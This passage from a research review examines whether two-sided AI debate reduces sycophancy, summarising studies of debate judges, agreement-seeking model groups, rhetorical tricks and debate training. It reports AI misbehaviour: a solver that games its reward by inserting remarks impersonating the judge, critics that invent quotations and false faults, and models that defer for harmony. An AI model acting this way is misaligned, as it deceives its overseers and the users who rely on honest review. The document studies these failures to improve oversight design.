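Debate made GPT-5.2's verdicts depend more on the planted belief, even though its accuracy, averaged over both beliefs, rose by one point. The average alone would not show this greater dependence. Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate and less dependent on the belief, but still followed a false belief 80% of the time.

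Part of the effect came from judges following the prompt, which told them to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it only if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A user's "I think this is ready" is a much weaker instruction, but the results are still a good reason to hide the user's view from the judge instead of relying on the advocates to outweigh it.

None of these experiments measured approval-driven bias directly. Khan and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues and the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues measured accuracy among judges whose beliefs were their own or came from a system prompt, but no judge was trying to please a user. A direct test would review the same drafts under three conditions, with the sentence "I wrote this" shown to nobody, only to the advocates, or only to the judge. Comparing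 the verdicts would show how much the sentence changes them and whether it does so by changing the advocates' arguments or by influencing the judge directly.

### Discussions in which models seek agreement

Researchers also use "debate" for a procedure in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and try to agree. No model has to defend a side, so the models can defer to one another as they do to users.

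*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy among debating models as agreement that puts harmony ahead of the task. Its main measure is how often the models fail to all reach the right answer on questions where they first disagreed and at least one was right. For two copies of Llama 3.3 on common-sense questions, this failure rate was 86%. The pair's accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 85.0% for one model working alone.

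When a separate judge made the final decision, the failure rate fell to 41% and accuracy rose to 85.3%. The two failure rates aren't quite comparable, because without a judge it counts as a failure if both models stand firm, whereas a judge always has to choose. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and it was only slightly higher with the judge.

Yao and colleagues also used prompts to set each model's agreeableness on an eight-step scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Discussions went worst when all the models were highly agreeable and best with a mixture. When a judge decided the outcome, changing its agreeableness made little difference. The scale covered agreement with other models, so this result doesn't show that the judge would resist a user.

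Larger groups don't necessarily solve the problem. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which discussion lowered accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges discussed a debate after watching it. A judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, or 54% when the panel had to agree, while judges in the majority changed theirs at most 8% of the time. Judges in the minority also gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. However, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models.

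Two-sided review avoids some of this because an advocate can concede a point but can't change sides. If there are several judges, they should vote separately, at least when they are copies of one model.

### Persuasive arguments for the wrong side

An advocate rewarded for winning may learn to persuade the judge instead of finding the truth. Khan and colleagues tested this by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model predicted the judge would like best. When two debaters argued against each other, the judge became more accurate as they became more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill. When a single adviser became more persuasive, the judge became less accurate.

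This advantage for the truth depends on the debate and the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so the average trick would probably work less well. Debaters that practised on human judges might use such tricks more effectively.

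Of the people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The first group may simply have been more careful readers, but the difference is some support for requiring advocates to quote the draft and the judge to rule on each charge separately.

A user who hears only one side has less protection against false claims. In conversations between people and a single model, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who started out unsure. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth.

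The best evidence from training comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the solver trained alone, its reward rose while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to add remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. When the same model also trained as a critic that received 1 − r, where r is the solver's reward, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

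These benefits depended on a word limit. Without one, the critic won almost every debate by learning to write longer arguments, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The experiment didn't test sycophancy towards users, which Kenton and colleagues leave for future work.

### Invented faults in good work

The formula 1 − r rewards the attacker for any doubt it raises, even about flawless work. In the 2026 training experiment, one version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. The critic often followed this instruction early in training, but by the end it rarely did and instead quibbled about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question,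 and the judge often believed it.

A program can check whether a critic's quotation appears in the draft, but not whether the objection to it is petty. Giving the solver a rebuttal helped the weakened judge in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Rebuttals are more valuable here, because the critics in those experiments were free to agree with the answer and mostly erred by approving wrong answers rather than by inventing faults. Adding such a critic hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct work.

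A critic that may agree is therefore less likely to invent faults, but if it knows what the user hopes to hear, it may agree for that reason. Blinding the critic removes much of this risk. Another option is to keep the attacker's assigned role but change its reward, so that it gains one point for each charge the judge upholds and loses k points for each one the judge rejects. If a charge has a probability p of being upheld, making it is worth

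p − k(1 − p).

With k = 2, a charge is worth making only if it has more than a two-in-three chance of being upheld, and an attacker that finds nothing serious does best by saying so. This still relies on a judge that can recognise an invented fault, and none of these experiments tested it.

### Equal time for unequal cases

Two opposing speeches of the same length can also make a settled question look open. Suppose the user's draft is a leaflet that correctly says antibiotics don't work against colds. An attacker who has to dispute this will produce something that sounds like an argument, and a reader may conclude that experts disagree.

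In the COVID-19 study, debate overturned 13% to 17% of people's correct answers. The study had no group that simply answered twice, so some of these people might have changed their minds without the debate. Debate also corrected more than 40% of wrong answers, and on average it moved people's confidence towards the truth in both groups.

Some AI judges became less accurate after debate. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy without planted beliefs fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. A designer should therefore first test the judge on questions with known answers, and not use it for two-sided review if debate makes it less accurate on them.

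The rules can also allow for one-sided cases. Irving and colleagues let debaters agree, and an attacker reviewing a draft could report no serious faults. The judge should be free to reject every criticism. The user should then see the verdict and the criticisms the judge upheld, rather than both sides' arguments at equal length. If the judge rejects the attack on the leaflet's claim about antibiotics, the reply doesn't need to mention that attack.
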